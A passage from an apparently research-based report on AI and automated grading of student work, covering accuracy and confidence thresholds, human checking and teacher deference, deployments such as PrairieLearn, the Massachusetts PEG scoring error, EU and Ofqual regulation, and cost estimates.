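| gpt-oss-20b | 89% | 78–87% |
| The three together | 93% | 26–58% |
| People grading everything | 91–95% | – |

The time saved is the closest figure to coverage. The ensemble's error rate of about 7% includes the grades that people supplied. The ensemble was as accurate as a typical human grader because the models disagreed more often, so people checked more answers. The same threshold was too lenient for each model alone and let through many confident mistakes.

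Checking mattered most for students whose work the models had graded inaccurately. Without it, the ensemble graded one student's assignment 3.2 points below the lowest human grade on a ten-point scale. Checking brought every assignment grade to within 0.4 points of the human graders' range.

The human benchmark overstates how accurate people are, however. Korthals and colleagues defined the right score as the one their graders gave most often, and accepted all tied scores. Three people graded most of the test assignments. If all three gave different scores, each counted as right, so no grader could be counted wrong on the most disputed answers.

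The researchers later tried GPT-5 and a second ensemble, which combined it with two weaker models. With human checks, GPT-5 put 87% of course grades within the human range and saved 93% of the grading time. The ensemble put 96% within the range but saved only about 40% of the time. It isn't clear how much of the ensemble's advantage came from useful disagreement between its models and how much came from people grading far more answers by hand. Having people check the same number of GPT-5's grades would have separated these two effects. Korthals and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-5 might make human checks unnecessary. Without human checks, 78% of GPT-5's course grades were within the human range and the rest were at most 0.6 points outside it. This is encouraging for code and short texts, but the study didn't test handwriting or drawings.

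### Confidence in scores for drawings

For drawings, a program can alter the image and check whether the score changes. Fang and colleagues did this with the small vision model they had trained to sort school science drawings into three levels. They made 20 slightly cropped or rotated copies of each drawing, and the model gave a probability for each level on every copy. They then averaged the probabilities from the 15 copies with the most decisive results. The level with the highest average became the score, and that average became the confidence.

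At full coverage, this method scored 21% of the drawings wrongly, compared with 23% when each drawing was scored only once. Judging by the published percentages, the test sets held about 360 drawings in total, and the extra copies corrected a net eight of them.

Fang and colleagues propose sending drawings scored with low confidence to a teacher, but they give no coverage or error rate for any threshold. Their evidence for the confidence measure is a correlation of 0.65 between average confidence and accuracy across the levels of the six questions. This means the model's confidence tended to be higher for the kinds of drawing it scored more accurately. It doesn't show whether confidence is lower for wrong scores than for correct scores on similar drawings, which a teacher needs to know when deciding whether to check a particular drawing.

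### Do people catch the errors?

All these methods assume that a person who checks a doubtful grade will correct it. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested this assumption in an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers in Greece, described in Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. Every teacher saw a student's work with a score that the researchers had deliberately set wrong. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, they randomly assigned the teachers to two groups, telling one that a fellow teacher had given the score and the other that an AI system had.

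PsyPost reports on teachers who saw work with a score of 5 out of 10 and a checklist showing which parts were right. Some saw work that deserved an 8, and others saw work that deserved a 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and they were more likely to accept the unfairly harsh score if they believed it came from AI.

The checklist had made the error much easier to find. In a real exam, the reviewer would have to find a misread symbol or a missing step without that help, and might miss more errors. But the teachers were grading for a study, and might take more care when a real student's result depended on them.

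The experiment compares two sources of a suggested score, so it doesn't show how teachers would have graded without a suggestion. In the plan for a registered trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, school teachers grade short examples with no AI input, with a suggested grade, or with a suggested grade and a brief explanation.

In *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025), many teachers described checking and revising AI feedback as essential and empowering. Their reports show that they were willing to correct the AI, but not how many of its errors they found.

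Examiners could defer to the model's grades, which would undo part of the benefit of having a person check them. At the physics camp, the grades that GPT-5.5 flagged included about 60 of the roughly 147 large errors. If examiners corrected all 60, 87 would remain, but if they accepted a third of the wrong grades they were shown, 107 would remain. Korthals and colleagues' results don't include this effect, because their human graders had scored the answers without seeing the models' grades. An exam could likewise hide the model's score until the examiner has chosen one, though the examiner would then have to grade the answer from scratch.

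A person who checks only the doubtful grades also learns nothing about the confident ones, where most of the camp's large errors were. Regrading a random sample of accepted answers can estimate how many were misgraded. If a person regrades 100 of them and finds five errors, the true error rate is probably between 2% and 11%. Such a sample would also catch generous full-credit grades that the chemistry filter lets through and students have little reason to report.

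## Use in real courses and public exams

Some university courses now grade student work with language models. Several large public exams also use automated scoring, but the best-documented of these exams rely on older systems that score only essays. News reports tend to call both kinds of system "AI grading", so readers can mistake a failure of one for evidence about the other.

### Language models and older scoring engines

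*Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for the English regulator Ofqual, compares older scoring engines with language models. An older engine has to be trained separately for each question. People first score many answers to that question, and the engine learns which measurable features, such as length and spelling errors, best predict their scores. A language model can grade a new question from its rubric alone.

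| Property | Feature-based engine | Language model with a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Experts can fully explain a score | Yes | No |
| The same answer always gets the same score | Yes | Not necessarily |
| The builders control the training data | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from human marking | Yes | No |
| It may learn bias from other training data | No | Yes |

The "no" for bias from human marking assumes the prompt contains no human-marked examples. Williamson treats the reliability of marks from both kinds of system as something only testing can establish.

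### Language models in university courses

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign has piloted AI grading on the assessment platform PrairieLearn since autumn 2025. PrairieLearn opened the tool to all its instructors in May 2026 (Aenlle, *Use AI to grade hundreds of open ended submissions in minutes*, 2026). The tool accepts typed answers and photographs of handwriting. Instructors choose GPT 5.4-mini, GPT 5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model selects which items in their rubric apply. It also outputs an explanation of each decision and a transcription of any handwriting.

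Grades from course staff override the model's. But PrairieLearn recommends reserving human review "for the cases that need it", so the model's grade can stand without anyone looking at the answer.

PrairieLearn advertises over 99% accuracy per rubric item for its own product, but only when student work is clear and the rubric is well matched. Even at 99%, if errors were independent, about 7% of answers to a question with seven rubric items would have at least one grading mistake, or about 16 students in a class of 240.

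In an earlier study of the tool, Levine and colleagues, including Aenlle, found lower accuracy on the work that mattered most for grades. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, reached at least 96% on the three questions from an extra-credit exercise that students did in groups during lectures, but only 89% and 93% on the two questions from supervised midterm exams. The exam questions were different, so the setting may not explain the whole gap. But students photographed their exam answers with document cameras that sometimes produced blurred images, and students under time pressure can't always provide the clear work that the 99% figure depends on.

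The students in that study saw only human grades. Aenlle reports that instructors and teaching assistants in the pilot found the tool as accurate as human graders for their needs, but doesn't say how many gave an opinion or how they compared the two.

The University of Zurich is also working on AI-assisted exam grading. According to its *Practical Considerations on the EU AI Act*, the project distinguishes assisted, semi-automated and automated grading, and requires that human graders can monitor the system and intervene. The document contains no accuracy figures.

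### Scoring engines in public exams

Massachusetts uses automated scoring for only one answer format in its state tests, the English essay. People score all the other open answers, including those in maths and science, according to *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays* from the state's education department (DESE). In grades 3 to 8, a computer scores every essay first, and people then score 10% of them again. In grade 10, a computer and a person each score every essay.

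Rhode Island gives its students versions of the same tests, and the Rhode Island Department of Education's *2025 RICAS Technical Report* describes the scoring engine in detail. The engine, Measurement Incorporated's Project Essay Grade (PEG), isn't a language model. For each essay question, the company aims to collect about 2,000 human-scored answers. PEG calculates about 850 features of each answer, from word count to measures of how smoothly the writing flows. It then tries hundreds of algorithms for predicting the human scores from these features, and the final score is a weighted combination of the best algorithms' predictions. A lecturer with 200 students would have far too few answers to train such a system.

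Before using PEG on a question, the company tested it on about 300 other essays. PEG's quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with human scores ranged from 0.79 to 0.94, compared with 0.77 to 0.96 between two people. The rules allowed PEG's QWK to be up to 0.10 below the human one, and one grade 8 model passed narrowly, with 0.80 compared with 0.89 between two people.

Agreement between human scorers also varied by answer format. On maths questions with open answers, two people's scores had a QWK between 0.85 and 0.98. On two questions that asked for short written answers about a reading passage, the figures were 0.67 and 0.61. Each figure is based on more than 7,000 answers. A QWK of 0.65 would put a language model close to the human level on such reading questions but well below it in maths.

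PEG sends the 10% of essays on which it is least confident to the most accurate human scorers. It also sends human scorers essays that seem off topic, copied from the prompt or written in another language. Texas used a similar arrangement in 2024 (Texas Education Agency, *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*). The ACT, an American college admissions test, has its own essay-scoring engine, CRASE5 (ACT, 2026).

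New Zealand scores the writing part of its national literacy assessment automatically. In 2025 it used a commercial system, and people marked the essays near the pass boundary. Its qualifications authority, NZQA, has also built its own model, which it has so far used for quality checks and plans to deploy. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared that model with human markers on four writing tasks, each with about 8,000 to 10,800 essays. Markers scored each essay from 1 to 4 on content, structure, language and accuracy.

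The model gave the same score as the human marker 80% of the time and came within one point 99.8% of the time, with an average QWK of 0.72. Dong and colleagues consider this better than typical agreement between two people, which they put at about 0.6. But the 0.6 comes from other essays, so the comparison is rough. People had marked only the essays near the pass boundary, so the review doesn't show how the model scores very strong or very weak writing.

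The model's scores were less spread out than the human scores, and the model often gave a 3 where a person had given a 4. Open language models showed the same tendency on American school essays. The review evaluates the scores, not the technology behind them, so it isn't evidence for or against language models in particular.

Dong and colleagues also point out that a small programming choice can change a student's result. NZQA's model produces scores with two decimal places, which then have to be rounded to whole numbers. The programming languages Python and R round halves to the nearest even number by default, so 2.5 becomes 2 rather than the 3 that ordinary school rounding gives.

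### The Massachusetts scoring error

In 2025, Massachusetts gave about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong score, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com report. An elementary school teacher in Lowell found the problem in July after noticing that some scores didn't fit the essays. A district official reread three of the essays. One score seemed to be off by one point and another by two. The third essay had received 0 out of 7, and the official thought it deserved a 6.

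The state gives districts preliminary results each year so they can report such problems. Its testing contractor, Cognia, had the affected essays rescored, and the state said it had resolved the issue by early August. Families usually receive full reports in the autumn.

The state said that the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, which isn't quite consistent with its figure of 1,400 essays, or almost ten per district.

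The engine was almost certainly PEG, because Measurement Incorporated scored answers from Massachusetts and Rhode Island in a single pool that year. The incident is therefore weak evidence about language models. It may also be weak evidence about PEG's accuracy, since the state blamed a temporary "technical issue", which could mean that PEG itself scored the essays incorrectly or that a fault elsewhere produced the wrong scores.

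This case is more useful as a test of the safeguards. The state says that people also score 10% of the essays in grades 3 to 8. If the state had picked those essays at random, they would have included about 140 of the faulty ones. Average agreement would hardly have changed, because 140 essays are a tiny share of 75,000. But a list of the largest gaps between human and computer scores would have included an essay that one scored 0 and the other scored 6.

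It isn't clear that such a list could have existed. The Rhode Island report states that the scoring process "yields no paired human–machine scores" for essays, which conflicts with Massachusetts' description of second scores. Both states may be referring to the 10% of essays on which PEG was least confident, with the human score replacing the engine's. If so, nobody would have checked the scores PEG was more confident in.

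The Lowell official suggested that having people score 10% of the essays may not be enough. How the state chooses those essays probably matters more. With an error this common, a random sample of only 1,600 essays would have had a 95% chance of including at least one faulty score, though someone would have had to compare that score with a human one to catch the error.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Schools and universities may still use them, but from 2 December 2027 the systems must meet requirements for data quality, documentation, transparency and human oversight. The EU postponed this date from 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The amendment that made the change took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

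The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 (*Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*) classify "AI-powered grading systems that determine a student's final grade" as high-risk, along with systems that produce intermediate grades counting towards it. Tools that only give feedback during learning are generally not classified as high-risk.

A grading tool still counts as high-risk if a teacher confirms every grade. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page includes tools that analyse quizzes and exams by "proposing grades" in its examples of high-risk systems. A practice tool can also become high-risk if a teacher uses its reports to decide students' marks.

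The guidelines exempt software that only calculates a weighted average of existing grades. They also exempt a tool that looks for unusual patterns in an instructor's past grading, as long as a person investigates what it finds. It is less clear how the exemption would apply to a language model that grades every script a second time and flags disagreements with the examiner, because it looks for human mistakes but also evaluates each student's work.

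The e-Assessment Association argues in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* that regulation should distinguish more carefully between uses of AI. The association is a trade body whose members would benefit from lighter rules.

### Ofqual's position

England's rules are stricter about who awards the mark. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) described AI as "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking" and confirmed that Ofqual's regulations don't allow AI to be "the sole mechanism for awarding marks". Ofqual had told exam boards the same in September 2023, according to *Exams*, an article in the education magazine Tes.

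Gateway Qualifications also applies the ban to assessments that schools and colleges mark themselves, because Ofqual defines an assessor as a person (*AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work*).

Ofqual's regulations require human judgement, and it wants students to be able to challenge a mark and get a reliable explanation of how it was decided, so better agreement with examiners wouldn't be enough to change its position. A language model can always produce an explanation, but it may not reflect what determined the mark. Williamson likewise argues that agreement with human marks can't show on its own that a mark measures what the exam is supposed to measure.

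Ofqual supports using AI to check human marking and to train new markers. Tes reported that the exam board AQA planned to trial such checks by comparing AI marks with those examiners had given in GCSEs and A-levels. A model that makes many mistakes can still help check marking, because an examiner looks at the answer again before any mark changes.

Williamson does not say how much human involvement is enough for accountability. An examiner who approves each suggested mark after a glance might satisfy a rule against marking by AI alone, but the experiment with Greek teachers suggests that people in this position accept some wrong scores.

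### What students and teachers accept

Ofqual argues that students expect trained human examiners to mark their exams, but it gives no survey figures. Participation in research isn't a good substitute for a survey. In the study of the chemistry exam at ETH Zurich, 296 of 459 students (64%) agreed to take part, but they knew that only the teaching assistants' grades would count, so their consent doesn't show that they would accept a grade from a model.

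The Greek experiment, with more than 1,300 teachers, is better evidence about behaviour, but it measures how far teachers deferred to a suggested score. A teacher might defer and still oppose automated grading in their own school.

### What grading with a model costs

Computing costs are low. Cvengros and Kortemeyer spent about $100 to have o4-mini grade the 296 chemistry exams, or roughly 34 cents per student. The grading took about three hours, with up to 30 requests running at once. Aenlle gives the following costs and times for two PrairieLearn questions.

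| Model | 140 typed answers | 240 handwritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4-mini | $0.30, 20 seconds | $1.00, 1 minute |
| GPT 5.4 | $0.80, 30 seconds | $3.80, 2 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.80, 80 seconds | $11.80, 6 minutes |

Handwritten answers cost more to grade than typed ones, and PrairieLearn recommends its most expensive model for them. That model still costs only about five cents per handwritten answer. Checking each of the 240 answers for just 15 seconds would take a person an hour. A teaching assistant costs ETH Zurich $44 an hour, which is almost four times what the model would cost for the same answers.

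Any saving therefore depends mainly on how much grading people still do. Grading the chemistry exam for all 459 students took sixteen assistants five hours each and cost about $3,500. For the 296 students in the study, grading would cost an estimated $1,225 if people graded half the answers, compared with $2,250 if they graded all of them. People's time accounts for $1,125 of the lower figure.

The $1,400 spent on scanning would eliminate the saving, but that figure is unusually high, partly because the staff also had to remove students' names for research. The work took two people a little over half a day. At an assistant's wage, about ten hours of work would cost $440 and leave a saving of roughly $585. If scanning cost $440, people could grade about three quarters of the answers before the saving disappeared, compared with only a third if it cost $1,400.

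Checking half the answers could also take more than half the time, because the filters mostly send answers with low or surprising scores for checking, and these are often harder to grade than a correct answer. The estimate leaves out the work of setting up the system, testing the rubric, regrading a random sample of accepted answers and handling complaints. In the EU, legal compliance will add further costs.

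Automated grading may also reduce what people learn from marking. Cvengros and Kortemeyer note that assistants learn about their subject and about teaching by grading, especially from unusual answers, and suggest that a model could leave the more instructive answers to people. Williamson is more concerned that a system with less human marking could gradually lose the expertise needed to check the machines.

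### What each use requires

Levine and colleagues consider Gemini 3 Flash accurate enough for practice problems, provided that students know the feedback may be wrong. This seems reasonable, since quick feedback lets students correct a misunderstanding before it affects a grade. But the model gave undeserved credit 2.5 times as often as it wrongly withheld credit. Students whose wrong work is marked right have no reason to look again, unlike those whose correct work is marked wrong. Models also tend to read incorrect work less accurately, so the students who most need feedback may get the worst feedback. The number of wrong answers a tool accepts therefore matters when choosing one for practice, and overall accuracy doesn't show it.

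Course marks need more checking, because a mistake stays on the student's record. An instructor can grade some answers to each question by hand before seeing the model's scores, then compare the two. The comparison has to be made separately for each question, since a good average can hide poor grading on one question, such as one with a graph the model can't read. If a sample of 50 answers contains no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 6%, and it takes about 300 answers without one to bring that limit down to 1%. The instructor should also recheck some full-credit answers, because appeals rarely reveal marks that are too high. Answers may also contain text meant to influence the grader.

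When a score decides who passes, small errors matter most near the pass mark. On the Belgian entrance exam, nearly all the scripts whose pass-or-fail result changed under Gemini's grading had official scores close to the pass mark. New Zealand addresses this problem by having people mark essays near the pass mark. That wouldn't have helped the student in Lowell whose essay deserved 6 out of 7 but got 0, because a 0 is too far below the pass mark to be checked. Pass-or-fail exams therefore also need random checks of scores far from the pass mark.

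Grading must be even more reliable when candidates compete for a fixed number of places, because undeserved points for one candidate can deprive another of a place. The losing candidate can't discover the mistake by reviewing their own script, because it is in someone else's. It is therefore safer to have a person independently mark the script of every candidate with a realistic chance of a place than to use a model's scores and correct them only when someone complains.
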